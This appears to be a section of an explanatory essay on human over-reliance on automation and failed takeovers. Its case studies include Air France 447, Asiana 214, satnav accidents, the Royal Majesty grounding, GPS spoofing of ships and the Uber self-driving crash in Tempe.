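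Letting a skill fade is reasonable as long as the device is available or its failure does little harm. A driver whose phone dies can stop and ask someone for directions, but an airline crew can't, so a skill the crew needs once in ten years may still be worth practising regularly. People can also misjudge how dependable a machine will remain. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or disable the satellites.

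Giving up a skill is riskier when people need it to check the machine. Someone with a calculator can forget long multiplication, but still needs to be able to estimate that 48 × 52 is about 2,500 to notice that an answer of 24,960 must come from a typing error. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned least about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to catch the assistant's mistakes.

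## Pilots who must take back control

When an autopilot disconnects, the crew immediately need their flying skills in an aircraft that none of them has been flying. A pilot who has been flying by hand already knows the aircraft's speed, whether it is climbing, and how it responded to the last few control movements. A pilot who takes over from the autopilot has to notice that something has changed and work out what the aircraft is doing while it keeps moving. Before flying by hand, the pilot also has to find out which automatic functions are still running and in which *mode*, the setting that determines what they control.

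Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran an early test of this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. Participants did a car-navigation task with an expert system (a program that recommends decisions from stored rules), and the experimenters varied how much of the decision-making participants kept. When the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. People using the automation still took in the data but understood it less well. Those who had kept a moderate share of the decision-making coped better than those who had handed it all over.

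Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because people understand a situation less well when they watch someone else make decisions than when they make their own. The task didn't involve handling controls, so it tested only the mental part of taking over.

### A dispute about the price of automation

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or if it did more within one stage. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it falls with every increase.

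The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for manual work after the automation failed. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased. Harm seemed most likely when a machine went from analysing information to choosing actions. Christopher Wickens, one of the team, calls the pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Only about half of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, and few of them involved professionals doing realistic work.

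Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the effect among such professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power station's control room carried out test procedures on paper or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved and their handling of faults did not worsen, but their workload did not fall. They concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they had already questioned whether the existing data could guide the design of such workplaces.

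Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), defended their model with five objections:

- The fault was a valve that failed to close, while the procedure system went on working. The model predicts what happens when the aid itself fails.
- The test of situation awareness asked which readings were important, which an operator can know from training, and not what those readings were at the time.
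- The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.
- It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failure.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging. An aid that helps a crew find a fault should improve their response to it, but that improvement is little evidence of how crews respond when they have just lost their aid. The small number of crews can explain why no harm appeared, but can't easily explain why situation awareness increased. Wickens and colleagues need their objection to the test to explain that increase. The operators' ratings help them less, since people's reports about their own attention have been unreliable elsewhere.

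In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and repeated that evidence for the model in complex work was lacking. Wickens and colleagues themselves describe its application there as an open question. The trade-off is therefore reasonably well supported in simple laboratory tasks but unproven among experts in a control room. Two airline accidents show how a takeover can fail, but not how often this happens.

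### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French civil aviation safety investigators (BEA), reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time. The less experienced of the two copilots, who had 2,936 flying hours, was at the controls at 35,000 feet.

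Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can calculate the airspeed. The calculated speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers also switched to "alternate law", a set of control rules without the usual protection against stalling.

| Time | Altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|
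| 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 ft, climbing | The left-hand speed display is correct again, after 29 seconds. |
| 2:10:51 | Still climbing | The stall warning starts again and stays on. The copilot applies full thrust and continues to raise the nose. |
| Shortly after 2:11:06 | About 38,000 ft | The aircraft reaches its highest point. All three speed displays now agree. |
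| About 2:11:45 | About 35,000 ft | The captain has just returned. The warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 ft a minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | Falling | The copilot lowers the nose. The warning starts again. |
| 2:13:32 | Nearing 10,000 ft | The copilot announces the altitude. |
| 2:14:28 | Sea level | The aircraft hits the water with its nose 16° up. |

The crew noticed the fault almost at once. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds and mentioned the change to alternate law. He also saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. But the crew never worked out that the aircraft had stalled. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, the *angle of attack*, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the copilot flying mostly held it up.

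The stall warning made this harder to understand. It sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the stall had become far worse, with the angle of attack above 40°. At that angle the probes no longer measured speed properly, and the system treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning was therefore silent while the crew were doing the wrong thing, and it returned when the copilot began to correct the stall by lowering the nose, which made the readings valid again. The stall had also made the speed displays fail a second time, which would have looked like more evidence of broken instruments.

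Over-reliance explains little of this. The crew were not waiting for the autopilot to save them, and by failing to act on the stall warning they rejected correct machine output. Automation contributed less directly, because autopilots normally fly airliners at that altitude and pilots get little practice flying by hand there. The copilot may also have followed the flight director, whose steering bars disappeared and sometimes indicated a climb when they reappeared.

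The BEA attached more weight to training, displays and surprise. The copilot flying had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator four months earlier, but the BEA found that the crew had not been trained to handle it, or to fly by hand, at high altitude. No display clearly showed that the speeds disagreed. The failure also came without warning in a quiet cruise, and the startled copilots stopped dividing the work effectively. One read out the computer's messages in a disorganised way, and neither connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, under which they would have set a known pitch and thrust.

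### The criminal case

Courts have since disagreed about who was to blame, a question the BEA's report expressly does not address. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. It also faulted the lower court for ignoring the causal chain behind the pilots' actions.

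AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* explains that Air France was accused of failing to train crews for iced probes, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines about them. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, so the convictions may not stand. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* cites analysts who thought the ruling unlikely to change regulators' view of the accident. The judgment can be reconciled with the BEA's report, since two companies' failure to prepare a copilot for a situation can lead him to make the wrong control inputs.

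### Asiana 214

The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 did not realise in time that they needed to take over. On 6 July 2013 their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather, flown by a captain new to the 777, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing. The plane came in too low and too slow and struck a seawall. Three of the 307 people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

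The 777's autothrottle can hold a chosen speed by adjusting the engines. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* sets out how it stopped doing so:

1. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to bring it down faster. But the crew had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb.
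2. To stop the climb, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. That movement put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not control speed.

None of the three pilots noticed the change, and they narrowly missed a chance to undo it. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors would have returned the autothrottle to its speed-holding mode. The NTSB found that the crew had switched off the flight director of the pilot flying, but never had both off at once. Some Asiana pilots used to turn both off and then one back on, an informal practice that was not in Boeing's 777 manuals.

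At 500 feet the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, too fast for a stable approach. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing, but nobody made the 500-foot callouts. The instructor said "speed" at 90 feet, when they were flying at 110 knots instead of the intended 137. He added full thrust, but too late for the aircraft to climb clear.

HOLD is useful because it lets pilots make a temporary change in thrust by moving the levers, without disconnecting the autothrottle. Pilots of older aircraft had to disconnect it first, explained Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident. The airline argued that the crew "reasonably believed" the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land, as GBH's *Too Much Technology, Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014) reports. That belief had some basis, because in most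 other modes the autothrottle would have added thrust when the speed fell too low.

This is *mode confusion*, the mistaken belief that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. The Airbus crew near Strasbourg who entered a descent angle as a descent rate probably made the same kind of mistake. Endsley lists that crash alongside one at New York's LaGuardia airport in 1989, in which a Boeing 737 crew accidentally disarmed the autothrottle during take-off.

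Over-reliance explains much more of the San Francisco crash than of the Atlantic one. The airspeed displays were working and showed the speed falling, so a glance at them would have exposed the problem whatever mode the crew thought they were in. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Mismanaged approach, airspeed, misunderstanding of complex avionics led to Asiana flight 214* (2014). Hart was also describing a lack of knowledge. A pilot who doesn't know that HOLD exists for this situation cannot tell when to watch the speed more closely.

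The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating automatic speed control, monitoring airspeed poorly, and delaying too long before abandoning the landing. Contributing factors included complicated autothrottle and autopilot systems that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, poor communication, the pilot's insufficient training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. The mode display played some part, since the switch to HOLD changed only a small label that busy pilots could easily overlook. Surprise mattered less than it had for the Air France crew. The unwanted climb probably startled the pilot into pulling back the levers, but the speed then fell gradually, and three people were in a position to see it.

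### Failures in which nothing breaks

Asiana 214 is hard to fit into research on the lumberjack effect, which compares routine work with automation failure. Wickens and colleagues count an aid as failing when it suddenly becomes unavailable or makes errors. By that definition, Air France 447 involved an automation failure when the autopilot disconnected. Asiana 214 arguably did not, because its autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, but its crew also had to take back a task they thought the machine was doing.

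Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad, and uses three aviation events to challenge the narrow ones. Their point weakens the objection about the valve but does not remove it, because the control-room crews still had a working aid that helped them with the fault, whereas the Asiana crew had lost a function without knowing it. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes whether the cockpit conveys what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed. That question is more useful to a crew about to take over, who need to know that nothing is holding their speed, whether or not an engineer would call the autothrottle faulty.

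### The safety that automation has bought

Hart also said that "Automation has made aviation safer", and few specialists would dispute it. It is hard to say by how much, because engines, radar and training improved over the same decades and because prevented accidents don't generate accident reports.

A rough calculation shows how both halves of the trade-off can be true at once. Suppose crews who always fly by hand have one accident per million hours through ordinary slips, and that automation cuts this to 0.1. Suppose also that instruments fail ten times per million hours, and that the practised crews mishandle one such failure in 1,000 with fatal results, while crews used to automation mishandle one in 50. Then

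accidents per million hours by hand = 1 + 10 × 0.001 = 1.01

accidents per million hours with automation = 0.1 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.3.

Accidents fall by about 70%, even though crews are 20 times worse at handling a failure. But failed takeovers make up two-thirds of the remaining accidents, up from 1%. If crews mishandled at least one failure in 11, the automation would save no lives.

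## Following satellite navigation on land and at sea

Airline pilots train for automation failures, but car drivers use satnavs without any training, often on unfamiliar roads, and have to judge the instructions while steering. A satnav can mislead them at several points between being switched on and announcing a turn.

A satnav's receiver calculates the car's position by timing signals from several satellites, and the result may be several metres out. The software then moves that position onto the nearest road on its stored map, a step engineers call *map matching*. It also finds the driver's typed destination on the map.

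Next it searches for a route. The map is a network of short road segments, each with stored *attributes* such as its length, its surface and the height of any bridge over it. From these the software works out what each segment costs, usually in time, and looks for the connected segments with the lowest total:

cost of route = sum of (length of segment ÷ expected speed on it).

Finally, it turns the route into spoken instructions and arrows on a screen.

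Suppose the main road to a town is 60 km long and takes 40 minutes at 90 km/h, while a dirt track to the same town is 40 km long. If the map doesn't record the track's surface, the software may assume a speed of 80 km/h, calculate 30 minutes and choose the track. The drive actually takes two hours at 20 km/h. The route search has worked correctly, so nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### What 158 news reports show

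Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, studied cases in which such errors had serious consequences. They contacted police departments and safety agencies but found that nobody kept a record of satnav accidents, so they searched a database of English-language news from 2010 onwards. Removing duplicates and opinion columns left 158 incidents, ranging from fatal crashes to very long detours. Two of the researchers then classified the incidents. When they tested their method on 40 reports, their agreement about technological causes, corrected for chance, was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

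The reports gave enough detail to identify a technological cause in about 120 incidents.

| Step | What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the position | The receiver gave a wrong position | 0 |
| Finding the destination | The device chose the wrong place, as when skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, 715 km away | 15 |
| Reading the map | A road or other object was missing or wrong | 5 |
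| Reading the map | An attribute was missing or wrong | 64 |
| Choosing the route | The device offered a route without making its drawbacks clear, or misjudged what the driver wanted | 18 |
| Giving instructions | The words or the picture did not suit a complicated junction | 18 |

Missing or wrong attributes contributed to 53% of the incidents with a known technological cause. Thirty of the 64 cases concerned features of the road, such as its width or surface, and 17 concerned low bridges. Lorries were especially often affected, because a route search that ignores vehicle height will send a lorry wherever a car can go.

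The zero in the table needs a qualification. In three incidents, people drove along a railway that ran beside a road, and Lin and colleagues think map matching probably contributed. The software would have shown the car on the road instead of the track, and the drivers had little else to guide them in the dark.

The 158 incidents killed 52 people, but not all of them died because a driver believed a wrong instruction. Distraction played a part in 21 of the roughly 45 fatal incidents. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, which could happen even if the route is correct.

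In the reports that made clear whether drivers were local, 78% of drivers were away from their home area. Strangers have no memory of the place to check the instructions against, and heavy satnav users may know less even about places they have visited. But people also use satnav more away from home. We can't tell from the 78% whether strangers run a higher risk per trip without knowing what share of satnav trips they make.

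The 90 crashes were also unusual. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of them, compared with 15% in a representative sample of US crashes. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42%, compared with less than 2%. Part of the difference must come from what journalists choose to report. A lorry stuck under a bridge is more newsworthy than a minor collision at a traffic light, and its driver has a reason to mention the satnav.

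If satnav crashes had the same mix as other crashes, that bias could raise the share of single-vehicle crashes from 15% to 57% only if they were roughly seven times as likely as others to reach the news sample. For crashes into walls and bridges, the factor would have to be at least 35. A factor of seven is easy to believe and 35 less so, although some of the crashes happened in Britain and other countries whose roads differ from those in the US sample. Satnav probably does lead drivers into narrow lanes and under low bridges more often than they would go there unaided.

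The researchers couldn't calculate an accident rate because they didn't know the total number of incidents or trips. Newspapers tend to over-report deaths, which would inflate the share of fatal incidents. But when a lone driver dies without a witness, nobody may ever learn that a satnav was involved. Newspapers also don't report when a satnav helps a driver reach a hospital in time. The 52 deaths show that following a satnav can be fatal, but not that driving with one is more dangerous than driving without one.

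### Careless drivers or bad maps

One driver in the sample came to a motorway ramp at night. A railway ran directly beside the ramp, and both were to his right. When the device told him to turn right, he turned onto the railway. He drove along it for ten kilometres before a train came towards him, and he jumped out before it destroyed the car.

Another driver, also at night, approached a roundabout where the device's instruction was to take the first left. The first opening on the left was a motorway exit, which she was not allowed to enter. The instruction was correct if she counted only legal turns, but she counted the exit as the first left, drove the wrong way up the motorway and died.

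A Canadian couple travelling through Nevada chose the "shortest path" option on their satellite navigation device. The device routed them along a remote, little-maintained road and did not show what they were giving up for the shorter distance. They were stranded for 49 days, during which the husband died.

Witnesses to such incidents often ask how anyone could fail to notice a railway or a lake. Lin and colleagues accept that users err, but hold that designers are responsible for making the errors less likely. Their figure of 53% doesn't show how far drivers were at fault, because they were classifying technological causes and had no matching category for drivers who ignored a sign. An incident can easily have both kinds of cause. For example, a lorry may hit a bridge because the navigation system lacked the bridge's height and the driver didn't read the sign in front of it.

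It seems more useful to ask what the driver could have seen, and when. The lorry driver can check the sign against the height of the lorry and stop. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* reports that drivers in Herisau, Switzerland, keep getting stuck on a steep gravel path closed to vehicles. Signs mark the closure, so drivers who follow the satnav past them are clearly making a commission error, as is a lorry driver who ignores the height sign.

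The couple in Nevada could see little sign of trouble when they chose their road. A poor road often starts well and gets worse after many kilometres, when drivers are also reluctant to turn back. A British family in Australia took an unsealed road that they thought was a useful shortcut, and torrential rain turned it to mud and trapped them for four days. In these cases, the map lacked information the driver needed, and the view through the windscreen did not supply it. The driver at the roundabout is an intermediate case, since there may have been a no-entry sign, but she had to find it in the dark at a confusing junction.

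Recent cases divide in the same way. In February 2025 the press reported that navigation apps had sent tourists and ride-share passengers in Rio de Janeiro into neighbourhoods held by drug gangs, where several were shot dead. The OECD lists these reports under the title *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas*. The roads were passable, so the routes were good by the usual measure for choosing routes. A visitor driving there has no way to recognise the edge of gang territory. In November 2024 three men in northern India died when their car, reportedly following Google Maps, went off the broken end of a bridge near Bareilly. Police opened a case against road engineers as well as an unnamed Google Maps official, which seems fair, since a barrier across the road would have saved the men whatever the map showed.

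Lauren Rosenberg sued Google after a car hit her while she was following the company's walking directions along a Utah highway with no pavement. In 2011 a judge dismissed her claim against Google, holding that it owed her no legal duty.

A satnav can also do harm while giving its user good advice. A later study of news reports by Eve Schade, Gian-Luca Savino and Johannes Schöning found 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023 in which navigation systems disrupted traffic. Half were traffic jams, and a third involved heavy vehicles, often on roads too small for them. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation, holiday drivers near San Bernardino follow satnav advice off the jammed motorway every Easter and fill the villages with traffic. This is not over-reliance, since each driver may save ten minutes, but the software leaves everyone else's time out of its calculations.

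The map is more to blame than the jokes about drivers in lakes suggest, particularly when people are stranded in remote places. Drivers are more at fault at low bridges and closed roads, where there was usually a sign to warn them.

### The Royal Majesty

Ships' officers are much better placed than drivers to catch navigation errors because they have training, a second way of fixing their position, and an explicit duty to check it. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how a crew with all three went 17 nautical miles off course without noticing.

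The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, according to the NTSB, the cable to its GPS antenna separated. The company had moved the antenna a few months earlier to get a better signal, and the cable lay loose on the roof of the bridge, where anyone could trip over it.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*. It estimated the ship's position from the last known position, heading and speed, without allowing for wind or current pushing the ship sideways. It signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total and the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about the size of a playing card. The officers knew what the abbreviations meant, but testified that none of them saw them during more than 33 hours and eight changes of watch.

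The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read the mark, because they expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blanks. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position as though it were a real one. A steady wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship towards the shoals off Nantucket Island.

On average the ship drifted about half a nautical mile an hour (17 miles ÷ 33.5 hours). The crew had several checks that should have exposed the drift.

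| Check | What the crew had | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot's own position estimate, with a loud alarm if it differed from the GPS by more than 200 metres | No alarm | Both positions were now dead reckoning from heading and speed, so they agreed |
| Hourly positions plotted by hand on a paper chart | A ship on its planned route | The officers took the positions from the GPS |
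| A map laid over the radar picture | A ship on its planned route | The system placed the map using the GPS position |
| A buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | A radar echo at the expected time and place | It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away |
| A depth alarm, normally set to sound at 3 metres under the keel | No alarm | Someone had left it set at 0, as for a harbour |

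Johnson, Shea and Holloway, in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, call the ship's redundancy "skin deep". If two independent instruments are each wrong once in 1,000 voyages, both will be wrong on about one voyage in a million. If an officer copies the second figure from the first instrument, both figures will be wrong once in 1,000 voyages, though the chart appears to confirm the reading. Johnson and colleagues add that each officer assumed the others were using different sources, and so felt justified in using only the GPS.

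The ship also had Loran-C, an independent radio system with transmitters on land, which was working throughout. Near Bermuda it could differ from the GPS by up to a mile even when both were working properly, so an alarm comparing them would have needed a one-mile limit. The GPS error grew by half a mile an hour, so it would have passed that limit in about two hours. But the autopilot could take only one source at a time, and the officers treated Loran-C as a backup. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the ship was about 14 miles off course by then if the drift was steady, and Loran-C gave the right position just after the grounding.

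The evidence against the GPS grew stronger during the last evening. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from seeing the buoy he had found on radar, and he did not tell the master. At about 8:30 p.m. a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights. Nantucket has radio towers with red lights, but they are usually too far away to be seen from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

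He also told the master that he had seen the next buoy, when he hadn't. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The ship's written procedures required him to call the master if a mark failed to appear on time. Instead he reported a sighting based only on the GPS, and the master, who was trying to check the ship's progress, received it as an eyewitness report. A few minutes after the master left the bridge, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground at 10:25 p.m. Nobody was hurt, but the repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

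The NTSB put the watch officers' over-reliance first in its statement of probable cause. It also cited the cruise line's poor training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to heed the signs. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, with no classroom course, simulator or exam. All of these causes seem real, but over-reliance best explains the last two hours, when a single look at the Loran-C would have ended the error. Better design might have prevented the error, but an alarm to check that the officer on watch was awake would have made no difference.

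In its manual, the autopilot's manufacturer had warned that a navigator monitoring a faultless system might lose interest, and had proposed automating the monitoring as well.

Electronic navigation may also lead crews to leave less room for error. Johnson and colleagues report that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration warned in 2002 that some mariners were passing closer to known hazards because they trusted GPS to give their exact position. But many charts were based on surveys less accurate than GPS, so a crew could know precisely where their ship was and still hit a rock that the chart showed in the wrong place.

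Crews on newer ships can still trust a faulty GPS position. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes a ship with three GPS units, one of which began to give wrong positions, probably because of a faulty antenna. That unit fed the electronic chart, the radars and the identification system. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that it would normally have passed at 1,500. The pilot then looked out of the window, saw a navigation light showing red, which meant danger, and turned away. The light was evidence independent of the GPS, but he noticed it very late.

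### Jammed and faked signals

The cable on the Royal Majesty failed by accident, but armed forces now disrupt satellite signals on purpose, mainly to throw off drones and missiles, and this also affects merchant ships nearby. *Jamming* drowns out the signal with noise, so the receiver gets no position. The RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* explains that *spoofing* feeds the receiver false signals, so it shows a wrong position that looks genuine. News reports often call both "jamming".

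On 28 February 2026, the day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, GPS interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Gulf. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) attributes this figure to Windward, a shipping intelligence firm. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 1,735 interference events, most lasting three to four hours, on 655 ships by 3 March. Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant.

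Such positions are alarming but easy to recognize as false. An officer who sees the ship plotted in the middle of an airport knows that the GPS is wrong. A crew has no such warning when the error grows by half a mile an hour, as it did on the Royal Majesty. The number of ships affected is therefore a poor measure of how many crews were deceived.

The best-known recent grounding was of the container ship MSC Antonia, near Jeddah in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that a ship-tracking company concluded that fake signals had misled the crew. The ship's broadcast position had jumped around, at one point to about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Inside GNSS notes that the shipping line has not confirmed the cause.

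The jumps are good evidence of interference but weaker evidence about what the officers believed, since a position 80 km inland should have made them suspicious. The officers may have trusted a more plausible false position later, or they may have known that the GPS was useless and navigated badly without it. Over-reliance explains the grounding only if they were deceived. Tracking data cannot show whether they were, though records from the bridge could.

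The case for interference is weaker still in the collision of two tankers, Front Eagle and Adalynn, in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* points to sustained interference before the collision, but Lloyd's List dates Front Eagle's trouble to 15 June, more than 24 hours earlier. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, according to Reuters' *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*. Front Eagle's owner called it a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict. Neither Windward nor the owner is neutral, since Windward sells tracking data and the owner has a reputation to protect. False positions could have confused the crews, but each tanker could still have detected the other by radar, which works without satellites.

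Accidents of this kind seem rare given the amount of interference. According to GPS World's *RIN report how GNSS interference harms maritime safety*, a report by the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation, based on surveys of more than 100 experts and 300 captains, cites at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 that the mainstream media linked to interference, and hundreds of ships affected every day. Even 200 ships a day would add up to 73,000 disrupted days at sea in a year. Most crews evidently notice, or are in open water where a wrong position does no harm before the signal returns, though nobody has counted the near misses.

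Late on 29 January 2026, the crews of seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, noticed that their GPS had failed and radioed the traffic service to report it. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, found that one container ship's reported speed had briefly passed 100 knots. Local officials named a GPS test as the likely cause. All the ships reached port safely, but the night was clear, the fault was obvious and it lasted no more than an hour.

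After the Antonia grounding, the European Union's naval force in the Red Sea advised ships between Port Sudan and Jeddah to consider "traditional, non-electronic means of positioning" in its *Informational Message to the Shipping Industry* (EUNAVFOR ASPIDES, 2025). That means taking bearings on landmarks and plotting them on a chart. Doing so would have prevented the Royal Majesty's grounding, since its officers plotted their position on a chart every hour but took no bearings. But officers seldom need this skill while the satellites work, and using it takes longer than reading a number off a screen.

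## Drivers supervising cars that steer themselves

A driver who follows a satnav still has to steer, and so has to keep looking at the road. With *partial automation*, the car keeps itself in its lane and matches its speed to the traffic, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work this way. Engineers call them Level 2 systems, on a scale from 0 to 5 created by the engineering society SAE International.

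A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no supervising driver within its operating area. A Level 2 car can feel much the same as a Level 4 car on an uneventful trip, but when something goes wrong, the Level 2 driver has to notice it, often without any warning.

A driver supervising a car that steers itself must monitor it for long periods, which people do badly, and can lose track of the situation, as an airline crew can. A crew at cruising altitude may have a minute or more to recover, but a driver may have two or three seconds.

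### Taking over in time

Before cars that steer themselves were on sale, Dick de Waard and colleagues (1999) tested whether drivers would take over when the automation failed. Twenty people rode in a simulated car that drove itself on an automated highway, sometimes in a tightly spaced line of cars. When another vehicle merged in front, the automation failed to slow down. Half of the drivers never took over. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, another 14%, or about three people, reacted too late to avoid a collision, though the study's own summary mentions a gap of only 0.1 metres rather than a collision. Either way, only about a third responded in time.

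The drivers were in no real danger, which may have made them slower to act. They had also ridden a quarter of a second behind other cars, about seven metres at 100 km/h, so a car very close ahead may not have looked like a failure. De Waard and colleagues concluded that drivers who have to step in when a system fails should not have a passive role, and that the failure should be obvious.

Later experiments measured how long drivers take to resume control. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with study averages ranging from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration alerted them, and when they had already practised a takeover. They were slower if they had been using a handheld device.

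At 100 km/h, a car travels 75 metres in 2.7 seconds, the average time drivers took to take over in these experiments. The slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash, took longer. Most of the experiments also measured the time from an alert that signalled the driver to take over. A Level 2 driver may get no alert and has to notice the hazard first, which adds to the 2.7 seconds.

### The test car in Tempe

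On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing software to drive without human help, but had an employee at the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

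| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. | She had just looked down. |
| 5.2 | The laser sensor detected an unknown object, which the software treated as stationary. | She was looking down. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object. | She was looking down. |
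| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane. | She was looking down. |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it. | She was looking down. |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second. | She looked up about a second before impact. |
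| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. | She was looking at the road. |
| 0.02 | It disengaged when the operator took the wheel. | She began to steer left, at 39 mph. |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never identified that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to calculate where she was going. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

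Uber built in the one-second delay deliberately because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act, but it did not alert her that it was pausing. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that stopping in time then required a deceleration of about 0.85 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. The car could manage about 0.92 g on that road, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g and had not programmed the car to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

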